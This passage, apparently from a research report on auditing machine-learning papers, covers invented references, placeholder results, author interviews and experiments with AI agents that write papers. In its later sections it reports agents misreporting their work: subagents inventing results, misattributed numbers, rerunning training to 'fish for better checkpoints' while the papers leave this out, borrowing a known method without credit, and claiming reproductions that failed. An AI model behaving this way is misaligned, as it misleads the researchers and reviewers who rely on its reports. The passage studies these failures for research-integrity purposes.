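Even a perfect detector wouldn't show how often papers fail, because it would identify who wrote the text, not whether the text is true. Reiter (2026), an editor at the computational linguistics journal TACL, which uses detectors, says in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that people there check every suspected case and that rejecting a paper purely on a detector's output is bad practice.

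### Manuscripts that call their own results placeholders

Nihar Shah, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, searched for papers containing notes to replace the reported numbers before submission. He read the matches and discarded many ambiguous ones. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists twenty submissions to ICLR 2027, followed by preprints from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review.

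One ICLR submission has the table caption "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Ten of the twenty submissions include a similar note about numbers they report. Six others mention values "TBD" (to be determined), though Shah couldn't find any such values in two of them. Blanks are less serious than hypothetical numbers because readers can see that the result is missing.

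According to the abstract of one of the preprints, a method for proving theorems succeeds in 100.0% and 90.6% of cases on two tests. The figures come from a table captioned "Planning scenario, not measured results", but anyone who reads only the abstract will take them for measurements.

Shah points out that the notes don't show whether anyone ran the experiments, whether AI was involved or whether the authors meant to mislead. Somebody may have uploaded an old draft, or updated the numbers but not the caption. But if a caption is accurate, the paper reports results that nobody obtained.

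The list does not give a rate of fabrication, because the search finds only manuscripts in which somebody left the note. Twenty papers would be about 0.1% of the 19,619 submissions ICLR received for its 2026 conference, but the search would miss any paper whose author deleted the note. Such a paper would look finished, and the architecture check would seldom catch it, because an invented accuracy of 90.6% is consistent with almost any model.

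### Authors who could not explain their papers

In August 2026, Shah also informally picked ten TMLR submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to talk about them. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. In the seven conversations that took place, Shah asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more detailed ones about formulas and experimental choices. This account comes from 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

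For one paper, the authors answered every question. For three others, they could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. The remaining three papers each had a single author, who could not answer even basic questions. One of these authors couldn't find where the paper supported several key results claimed in its abstract. Two later sent written answers, which Pangram rated as 100% AI. TMLR's summary is that most authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

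These papers were already heading for rejection, so six out of seven is not an estimate for TMLR submissions in general. The author who answered every question admitted to a major error that Shah found in one of the paper's main claims, so an author's understanding of a paper doesn't guarantee that it is correct. An author who can't explain the paper may still have submitted correct results, but can't vouch for them or tell a reader whether "head 14" was a slip.

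The interviews took Shah 20 to 25 hours, including reading time, so TMLR will automate them. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 some authors will have to take an interview with a system called greCAPTCHA before their papers go to full review. In one type of question, the author has to pick the paper's actual result from several versions. In a test with 31 researchers, each questioned about a paper of their own and an unfamiliar one, the lowest error rate was about 20%, according to 机器之心's report. At that rate the system could misjudge one genuine author in five, so an editor would need other evidence before rejecting a paper.

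### What venues now check

TMLR's interviews are part of a wider response to growing submissions. 机器之心 also reports that the journal rejected about 6% of submissions without review in 2023 and now rejects about 53% that way. Since July 2026, an author who submits only single-author papers may submit two a year. The limit rises with the number of co-authors, to nine a year for someone whose papers all have nine authors.

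If a paper contains clear evidence that nobody checked a language model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to the user, arXiv bars all its authors from posting for a year. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR used detectors to flag suspicious reviews, and senior reviewers then judged them. Anyone who had posted a very poor review with false claims or invented references risked having their own submissions rejected.

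These rules cover how much people submit, who wrote the text, whether the references exist and whether someone can answer for the work. An honest author who types "small" instead of "medium" would comply with all of them. Another TMLR measure, introduced in July 2026, is the most likely to catch that mistake. Every submission now gets one AI-generated review of its soundness, in addition to the human reviews. That review could compare the paper with the configuration file, if the system has access to the file and someone instructs it to check.

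### Invented references at NeurIPS and in survey papers

Invented references are easier to count than false claims because a cited work either exists or doesn't. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its staff examined each reference that the software could not find and identified 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Each of these papers had passed review by three to five experts.

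*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 by type. In 66, nearly everything was invented, while 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real list of authors with the wrong title. One of the 100 is about interpretability and credits "Nanda, N." with a 2023 work on reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2. Neel Nanda is an interpretability researcher who wrote similar pieces that year, but no work with that title exists. The title would pass an architecture check because GPT-2 has enough layers for induction heads.

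An invented reference doesn't show that a model wrote the whole paper. GPTZero's head told Fortune (2026) that around half of the affected papers were probably written by AI or with heavy use of it. For the others, someone may have only asked a chatbot to complete the bibliography. Ansari traced one invented reference to an early version of another paper, which suggests that a language model, or perhaps an author, copied an existing error.

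İlter (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026) examined 50 survey papers on language models from late 2025 and early 2026. Of the 9,012 references to scholarly works that İlter could check, 13 were invented (0.14%, 95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Four papers contained invented references, and two of those four contained eleven of the 13.

Four of the 50 surveys (8%) contain at least one invented reference, compared with 1.1% of NeurIPS papers. But the surveys list 186 references on average, so each has many chances to include an invented one. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval around 8% runs from about 3% to 19%. 机器之心's report cites a study of biomedical papers in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from about 0.04% in 2023 to 0.57% in early 2026.

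İlter's paper replaces a January 2026 version that reported a much higher figure, with 17.0% of the references in the same 50 surveys said to be untraceable. A reader asked how this figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors, and İlter rechecked the data. The first version had taken the references from PDFs, and converting these to text often removed the spaces. When an identifier ran into the next word, the lookup failed and the software recorded the reference as invented.

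The new version reads the references from the authors' source files. Of the 939 references that the first version had classified as untraceable, the software could now automatically confirm 652 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 was among the 13 that İlter now considers invented. The first version had extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13. It also gave the period covered as sixteen months, when it was about four and a half.

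Even the improved software listed only five of the 13 invented references among the 49 possible inventions from its first pass. It classed the other eight as partial matches because they resembled real works, and İlter found them only by checking those matches too. Two invented references even had the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted. GPTZero's count for NeurIPS could be too low for the same reason. Its staff checked the references that the software flagged, which removes false alarms but can't recover invented references that the software accepted.

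### How to measure the missing rate

A study of architectural contradictions would run into the same difficulties, and they can be planned for. Suppose researchers draw 300 interpretability papers at random, check every mechanism claim and confirm no contradiction. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all such papers fail the check, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

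*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 papers the bound is 0.99%. With 95% confidence, then, no more than about 1% of papers would fail.

This bound assumes that the check finds every case. If it finds only a share *s* of them, the bound has to be divided by *s*. Bianchi and colleagues measured a share of 60% for their system, which would raise the bound to 1.7%.

| Papers checked, none confirmed | Upper bound if the check finds every case | Upper bound if it finds 60% |
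|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |

If the researchers do find cases, they can calculate a Wilson interval, as İlter did for references. Three confirmed papers out of 300 would give a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.9%. If the check finds only 60% of cases, the estimate would rise to 1.7%, with an interval from 0.6% to 4.8%.

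The 60% detection rate is uncertain, and it comes from a system that looks for mistakes of every kind. If the true rate were 50%, the bound for 300 papers would be 2.0%. The researchers would do better to measure their own rate by planting architectural errors in copies of sound papers. They could raise a head number above the model's limit, swap the names of two model sizes, or say that the MLP in a parallel layer reads from a head in the same layer. The check would probably catch most of the nonexistent heads and fewer of the impossible connections, so each type of error needs its own detection rate.

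When few papers fail, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms. If 1% of papers fail, and a check detects 60% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, then in a sample of 300 it would find about two of the three failing papers and raise about 15 false alarms. Only about one flag in nine would be right. Bianchi and colleagues measured a precision of 83%, but they were looking for mistakes that nearly every paper contains, so that figure would not apply here. A study that published the raw number of flags could repeat the error behind the 17% figure for references.

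To measure how often papers fail, an audit has to draw its sample from a complete list, such as all interpretability papers accepted at certain conferences in one year. A sample of desk-rejected papers, or of papers with high detector scores, would only show how often those kinds of papers fail. Accepted papers can't represent all submissions, because reviewers may have rejected some of the worst. ICLR also publishes its rejected and withdrawn submissions, so an audit of submissions could use those as well.

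The result also depends on how many papers make claims that can be checked against a specification. Claims about directions in activation space hardly ever can be checked this way. If only 120 of the 300 papers name components or connections that a reader can look up, finding no case gives an upper bound of 2.5% for papers of that kind. The study should report both figures. It should also account for authors with several papers in the sample. The formula treats papers as independent, but someone who misreads a configuration file once may do so in every paper, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

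A larger study could test whether AI-written papers fail more often. It would need about 765 papers in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 3% and 1%, even if the check made no errors. A text detector would have to assign the papers to groups, and every paper it put in the wrong group would make the two rates look more alike.

Bianchi and colleagues judged for themselves whether their system's flags were correct. In İlter's audit, an AI assistant drafted the verdicts and İlter reviewed them, but no second person judged the cases independently. For architectural claims, two people who know the model family should separately decide whether each flagged claim is wrong, without seeing the detector score or the authors' names. A third person could settle disagreements.

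The researchers should then write to the authors before counting a paper as a failure, because the experiment might have used another checkpoint. Shah's experience suggests also asking for the code or logs, because an author who doesn't understand the paper can have a chatbot write the reply.

Some cases will remain undecided, for example because a paper never names the exact checkpoint. İlter had four undecided references and reported the rate both without them (0.14%) and with all four counted as invented (0.19%). Two undecided cases would matter more in an audit of 300 papers that found no other failures, because the estimated rate would be zero without them and 0.7% with both counted as failures.

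## Experiments with papers written by AI agents

An auditor of published papers usually has only the finished text. When an AI agent does the research and writes the paper, the researchers running it also have the code, logs and raw results, so they can trace an error to its origin. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task by itself, writing and running code. Several experiments of this kind appeared in 2026. None was designed to test claims about mechanisms against architectures, but an architecture check could catch some of the errors in them, though it would miss many others.

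### 166 papers with their code and logs

FARS (Fully Automated Research System), built by the company Analemma, turns a research topic into a paper without human help. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe its four stages in *FARS*. One set of agents reads the literature and proposes a hypothesis, a second breaks the study into ordered experiments, a third runs them, and a fourth writes the paper. Every stage saves its output in a shared workspace. The writing agents link each central claim to its supporting experiments before drafting, and afterwards check the paper's numbers against the saved results.

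In a public run of 417 hours, FARS wrote 166 machine learning papers at a cost of about $1,120 each. It started from nine suggested topics but could choose others. Thirteen of the papers were about AI safety and alignment, although AI safety was not one of the suggested topics.

Volunteers then wrote 282 valid reviews, covering 140 of the papers. They had to compare each paper with its code, logs and raw output, and look for eight kinds of failure. They could also record a formal violation, but only for deception or for claims that the files contradict.

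| Failure | Example | Reviews describing it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | Unequal comparisons, or unfavourable runs left out | 64 | 22 |
| Internal contradictions | Different numbers for the same quantity | 37 | 19 |
| Poor language or reasoning | Vague generalities in place of evidence | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | The paper describes one model and the code runs another | 22 | 20 |
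| Invented results | Numbers that contradict the logs or appear in no file | 21 | 16 |
| Invented references | A cited work that does not exist | 16 | 13 |
| Errors in mathematics or logic | A proof with an unjustified step | 7 | 3 |
| False novelty | A known result presented as new | 5 | 1 |

In total, 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%), recorded a violation. The last column adds up to 98 because one review can describe several failures, so a violation counted in one row may concern a different failure. A language model sorted the reviews' text into the eight kinds of failure.

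Tang and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that the audit reliably catches the most serious failures, because nobody planted errors to measure how many the reviewers missed. For at least 31 of the 39 papers, only one reviewer recorded a violation. Some of those papers may have had just one reviewer, as 45 of the 140 did, but for others a second reviewer may have missed the problem or disagreed about it.

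Such papers also enter the ordinary literature. Analemma posted three of the 166 on arXiv, labelled as AI-generated, after a brief human check that left the results unchanged. One is about choosing which layers of a model should keep full attention. Its three reviewers gave it 6, 6 and 4 on a scale where 6 means acceptance, and one of them had questioned whether its files supported the paper.

### When the code runs a different model

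The failure closest to an architectural contradiction is a paper that describes one model while its code runs another. The FARS audit groups this failure with methods that don't exist in the literature and other mismatches between code and paper. The group totals 22 reviews, with no separate count for this failure.

An architecture check would catch some of these mismatches. Suppose a paper names GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, but the code ran GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Of the 384 heads in the medium model, 240 have a layer or head number that doesn't exist in the small one. If the paper reported one head picked at random, the check would expose the mismatch 62.5% of the time. With three such heads, it would do so about 95% of the time. Important heads are not spread evenly over a model, so these figures are only a guide.

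If the code ran the small model but the paper names the medium one, the check finds no impossible heads, because the medium model has every layer and head number that the small one has. The check also fails when both models have the same architecture. For example, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have the same layers and heads but different weights, so a paper could name the wrong one throughout without contradicting a configuration file.

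### Real numbers in the wrong place

In a benchmark called Into the Unknown, nine AI agents wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent works in the physical and computational sciences. A language model judged the 135 papers, and only 21 passed its integrity test. Commentators tended to describe such failures as fabrication. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined whether the agents had invented their numbers.

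The judge failed papers on 52% of the checks that compared the description of the method with the code and 38% of those that traced numbers to results, but on only 1% of the checks for values written into the code by hand. In one typical case, a paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files and 53 did not. Six of the 53 had no source in the files. The other 47 were misattributed, meaning the value appeared in the files only for a different experiment, model, run or statistic. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score came from the baseline. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run as the average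 of several.

The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones, and roughly a quarter to a third of all results in the labelled papers lacked support.

The 81% is weaker evidence against fabrication than it looks, because the agents' files contain so many values that almost any number matches one of them. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, about 88% still matched an entry somewhere. An invented number would often look like a real one that had been misattributed. For example, one paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Cases like the baseline's score are more convincing evidence of misattribution, because the value belongs to a closely related result that an agent could easily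 have confused with the right one.

### How to trace a number to its source

Because a simple search finds nearly every number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares labels. It works in three steps:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores each match by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell in the paper.
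3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the original only if its score passes a threshold and beats all of theirs.

If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* the set in the file's label and path, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| · |*C*|)

and the threshold is 0.12. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, which scored 0.38, and the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it.

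Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were correct. A plain search for the value would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. However, the checker certified only about a third of the numbers that had a proper source. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable, so the checker's failure to trace a number is not evidence that the number is wrong.

A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the traceable numbers (about 95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

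The checker skips whole numbers because most of them are counts, years or labels, so it would never test whether "head 14" exists. At most, it would use the phrase to look for the matching entry in the results.

### Misattributed numbers and the architecture check

A real result attributed to the wrong layer or head would usually pass an architecture check. Suppose the results file for GPT-2 small records that ablating head 6 of layer 9 lowers accuracy by 12.4 points, but the paper attributes this drop to head 9 of layer 6. The claim would pass because both heads exist. Swapping the layer and head numbers can never refer to a head that doesn't exist in this model, because it has as many layers as heads per layer.

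Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, so swapping the layer and head numbers would give a nonexistent head for a third of its heads. For example, counting from 0, head 5 of layer 20 would become head 20 of layer 5, but the heads in each layer are numbered only up to 15.

A number from the wrong model is even harder to catch, because the same accuracy or loss would be plausible for almost any language model. Checking it against the architecture can help only if the number describes the architecture, such as a share of the model's attention heads, or if the reported effect needs a connection that the named model lacks. For example, an attention head feeds into the MLP of its own layer in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M.

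### Sound engineering and unsound conclusions

An agent can also report every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits for each question. They fixed broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

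In the paper that scored 1, the agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agent tried a few signals from the model's internals, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own final review had included the same objection, that six hand-designed statistics can't show that no internal signal would help. Over many rounds of such criticism, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better test.

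An architecture check can't refute a claim that nothing inside a model carries a particular signal, because the claim doesn't depend on any component or connection that might be missing.

Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented experiments in the final papers. In five cases a subagent, which handles part of the task for the main agent, invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five. The graders knew that AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have encouraged weak negative results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same weaknesses.

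Agents in another test were less candid. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's gave no real improvement.

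Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let them get a better score by chance. Fable 5's records describe the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its paper mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both papers also explained in detail how their new mechanisms worked, although those mechanisms had little effect.

Here "mechanism" means part of a training method, not a circuit in a trained network. If an interpretability paper made the same mistake, for example by describing in detail a path through attention heads whose ablation has almost no effect, the result would be a false pass.

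### Detecting invented tables

Some papers have no real experiments behind them, and *BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers can accept such papers. The detector TAB-AUDIT, whose arithmetic test was described earlier, looks for signs of fabrication in a paper's tables.

Huang and colleagues built it on the idea that a language model can easily imitate a table's headings but not the irregular numbers that real experiments produce. The detector makes two copies of each table, one with the numbers masked and one with only the digits. A second language model then measures how predictable each copy is. The measure is perplexity:

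PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gives each one. A higher value means less predictable text. The main signal is the perplexity of the digits minus that of the headings, on a compressed scale. A table is more suspicious if its headings are conventional but its digits are unusual. The full detector also uses the table's shape and patterns such as repeated values or columns that rise too smoothly.

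The researchers had GPT-4o write 976 papers with invented results and collected 1,012 human-written papers on similar topics. They trained the detector on part of this collection and tested it on the rest, then on papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers were not in the training data.

| Papers with invented tables | AUROC | Share caught | Human papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |
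| Written by GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The AUROC of 0.883 means the detector still rates a GPT-5.2 paper as more suspicious than a human one 88% of the time. But a screening tool needs a threshold that flags few honest papers, and at that threshold the detector misses almost four in five GPT-5.2 papers. If 10 of 1,000 papers had tables invented the way GPT-5.2 invents them, the detector would flag about two of them, along with 53 honest papers. Training on GPT-5.2's papers might improve this. People may not do much better, since three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables had an AUROC of only 0.66.

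The detector combines a paper's tables by taking the median of each feature, so one invented table among five may barely change the result. It was also trained on language processing papers that report their results in tables, while many interpretability papers rely on heat maps and diagrams. Misattributed numbers may lack the signal that TAB-AUDIT detects, because their digits come from real measurements.

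### Which errors the architecture check would catch

For errors like those in these experiments, the outcome depends mostly on whether the error changes a component, a connection or a count.

| Error | Would the architecture check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The paper names a head or layer that the model lacks | Yes, once the reader knows the checkpoint and the counting convention |
| The code ran another model | Only if some reported detail doesn't fit the named model |
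| A real effect has the wrong layer or head label | Only if the wrong label is impossible |
| An accuracy or loss is invented | Almost never |
| A share of a small model's heads is invented | Often, if the percentage matches no whole number of heads |
| The paper reports the best of several repeated runs | No |
| The paper describes a possible mechanism that has little effect | No |
| The conclusion goes further than the experiments | Only if the conclusion itself requires something impossible |

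### Whether newer models make fewer errors

On the Into the Unknown benchmark, some newer models made far fewer errors of description. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16% of the checks comparing papers with code, and the later GPT-6 Astra failed none. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, while its predecessors Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were among six agents that failed between 56% and 84%.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, may have favoured its own papers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Opus 5.5 also found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's models, but it passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed more on the ranking of the developers than on the pass rates.

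Opus 5.5 did less well on the number-tracing checker. On average, the checker could certify 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, but only 14% in Opus 5.5's, barely more than the 12% for Opus 5. The judge looked at only two or three questions of this kind per paper, so Opus 5.5 may have been careful mainly with its headline results. Astra's figure comes from just four papers with 113 numbers.

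Epoch AI's test gives less reason to expect candour from newer models. Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in training. According to Owen and Bye, Astra based its solution on that method without mentioning it. The change that Fable 5.1 presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

None of these tests measured how often a model names a component that doesn't exist. An agent that reads the configuration file before writing should rarely make that mistake, and better agents will probably read it more often. The architecture check would then find fewer errors even if the agents' conclusions were no more reliable.

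### From agents' papers to submitted papers

The rates in these experiments don't apply to the papers that people submit. FARS kept its weak papers, whereas a person can generate twenty and submit the best. This selection could lower the rate of visible problems. Among FARS reviews that gave the lowest rating, 43.5% recorded an integrity violation, compared with 2% of those that gave a 6. Part of this gap must come from reviewers lowering their ratings because they found a violation.

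Submitted papers could also be worse. The agents in FARS and the Epoch AI test had computing resources and ran real experiments. Someone who asks a chatbot for a finished paper may have run no experiments, and invented numbers may then be more common than misattributed ones. TAB-AUDIT's collection can't be used to estimate how common invented numbers are, because its makers decided that about half of the papers would be invented.

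Interpretability papers are also scarce in these collections. Checking the 13 FARS papers on safety and alignment against the architectures of the models they study would be a start, since their code is public. But even if all 13 made checkable claims and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for such FARS papers would be about 21%. If the same were true of all 166 FARS papers, the bound would be 1.8%, and it would apply only to this version of FARS, not to human authors or other agents.

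## Checking a paper against its code, and the order in which to apply the checks

Researchers could trace the errors in the agents' papers because they had the code, logs and results. Readers of ordinary papers often have the code too, but comparing it with the paper takes far longer than looking up a head number. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) measures what this comparison adds in interpretability research.

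### What running the code adds

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer based on the coding agent Claude Code, and applied it to 30 interpretability projects. An AI agent had produced 20 of them. Ten of these tried to reproduce known findings, such as the circuit that copies names in GPT-2 small, and ten studied open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were published work by human researchers.

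MechEvalAgent works through a checklist of yes-or-no items in three groups:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the code does what the plan describes.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether repeating the experiment gives the same results to within 5%. The agent that repeats it has no access to the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.
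- **Generalizability:** whether the finding also holds for at least one new example and one other model.

The system goes through the list three times and passes an item only if it passed every time.

Human judges used the same checklist, ran the code themselves, and identified 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the judges had missed. Its verdicts matched the judges' on more than 80% of the items. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The restricted versions marked too many items as failures, especially those that needed an experiment, so a reviewer who only reads may raise false alarms as well as miss errors.

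Agreement of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because MechEvalAgent passed about three-quarters of the items, and two judges who each passed 75% of items at random would agree on 62.5% of them. The human judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. The judges rated MechEvalAgent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, which gives the 51 extra failures some support, though they were rating their own system.

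Some of the failures undermine a project's main claim. In one AI project, ablating the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. In another, the write-up's conclusion was that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A human-written project on removing concepts from models had no published code for its probes or its tests against attacks.

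In another AI project, the code switched to GPT-2 medium if the intended model failed to load. The human judge objected that the project hadn't justified the change. MechEvalAgent found that a loading error triggers the switch, and Bai and colleagues consider this finding more accurate. The reason for the switch doesn't matter for an architecture check, because the head numbers refer to whichever model ran.

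More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item. A single crashed or redundant block of code could be enough to fail, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were irreproducible. None of the items covers whether the model has the components that the paper names, so the study doesn't provide the missing failure rate for architecture checks either.

The human judges needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and 3.35 hours for the human-written ones. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an AI project and about an hour for a human one.

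### Finding conflicts between paper and code

A reader with less time can ask a language model to compare the paper with the code without running the code. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests how well this works. It uses 92 real conflicts, from 72 papers, that GitHub users had reported or researchers had found while trying to reproduce the work. It also includes 543 conflicts that GPT-5 planted in other code.

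Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 models, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real conflicts (46.7%). They also checked by hand the additional conflicts that two models reported in 20 papers, and 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85.7% of GPT-5's were correct. A reported conflict is therefore worth following up, but a report that lists none gives little assurance that the paper matches its code.

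The benchmark doesn't count a different default as a conflict if a configuration file or command-line option can select the paper's settings. It might therefore leave out the kind of mismatch that matters most to an architecture check, such as a script that loads GPT-2 medium by default when the paper is on GPT-2 small.

Models had the most trouble with important steps that are in the code but not in the paper. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that searches in both directions. Some of its agents look for each of the paper's claims in the code, while others start from the code and look for a description in the paper. With GPT-5.4, this raised the share of conflicts found, out of 92, from 58.7% to 80.4%. About 94% of the system's reports were correct, leaving aside valid reports of conflicts that the benchmark doesn't list.

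Liu and colleagues also ran Dude on 20 recent conference papers, where it produced 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones. A single model produced 29 valid reports and 3 invalid ones. A simpler group of agents without Dude's filters produced 46 valid reports but 21 invalid ones. Much of Dude's benefit therefore comes from filtering out trivial differences.

### How often agents can reproduce a result

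Even if the paper and the code agree, the experiment may not give the reported result. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The agents had the paper, any materials its authors had released and a budget of GPU time. A language model then graded each attempt from its logs and outputs.

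| Released by the authors | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Across all four agents, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. The agents reported 128 successes, so a reader shouldn't rely on an agent's own summary of a rerun.

A failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 attempts, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they couldn't tell agent errors from chance variation or errors in the papers. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and stronger agents might do better.

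In 38 attempts, the agent measured the wrong released file, such as a different checkpoint, and stronger agents made this mistake about as often as weaker ones. Errors in the papers may be partly responsible, since for seven of them the released model card or configuration file gives a different setting from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues don't report how many of these settings concern the architecture.

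Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that independent teams using coding agents contradicted each other's results on 242 of the 2,226 papers examined.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a research system of the same name on 16 interpretability papers. The system received each paper's claim, but not the paper or its code, and had to design an experiment to test the claim. Human experts rated its work at 87.2% for the use of data, 83.3% for design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores measure the quality of the work, not the share of papers reproduced. On the safety papers the system averaged only 67.4%, but Claude Code scored lower, at 48.2%.

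All 16 claims came from existing papers, and agreeing with a paper's original conclusion raises the rating. The test therefore doesn't show whether Mechanist would reject a false claim.

An agent may also "reproduce" a well-known circuit by recalling or guessing the published answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Its answers often matched the published ones, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial cues. A rerun by an agent is more convincing if its logs show the measurement and the claim is too recent for the model to have seen in training.

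### Within minutes: the paper alone

These results suggest starting with the checks that take the least work and rerunning an experiment only if the paper is important enough to justify it. The first five checks need only the paper, a list of the model's dimensions and a search engine.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Question for the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the checkpoint | A paper that names only a model family, or a closed model its authors couldn't open | A wrong name for a model of the same design | Which checkpoint and version did you run? |
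| List of components | A type of component that the model lacks | A real component with the wrong role | How do you define this component? |
| Layer and head numbers | A number that is too high under every usual way of counting | A real head with another head's result | Do you count from 0 or from 1? |
| Percentages | A share that no whole number of heads or prompts gives | An invented share that happens to be possible | What is the total, and did you average several runs? |
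| References | A cited work that doesn't exist | A real work that doesn't support the claim | Which work did you mean? |

A failure at this stage is a reason to ask a question, and the reader can continue with the other checks. Several failures with a common explanation, such as a wrong model size, are less worrying than several unrelated ones.

### Within an hour: the configuration and the code

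The reader next loads the configuration file of the exact checkpoint. Software libraries can build the network from this file without downloading the weights, and the printed list of modules shows whether each named component exists. For a claim about a connection, the reader must also read the code that builds a layer. This step catches impossible connections and components that exist in only some layers of a hybrid model, but it misses any false claim that the architecture allows.

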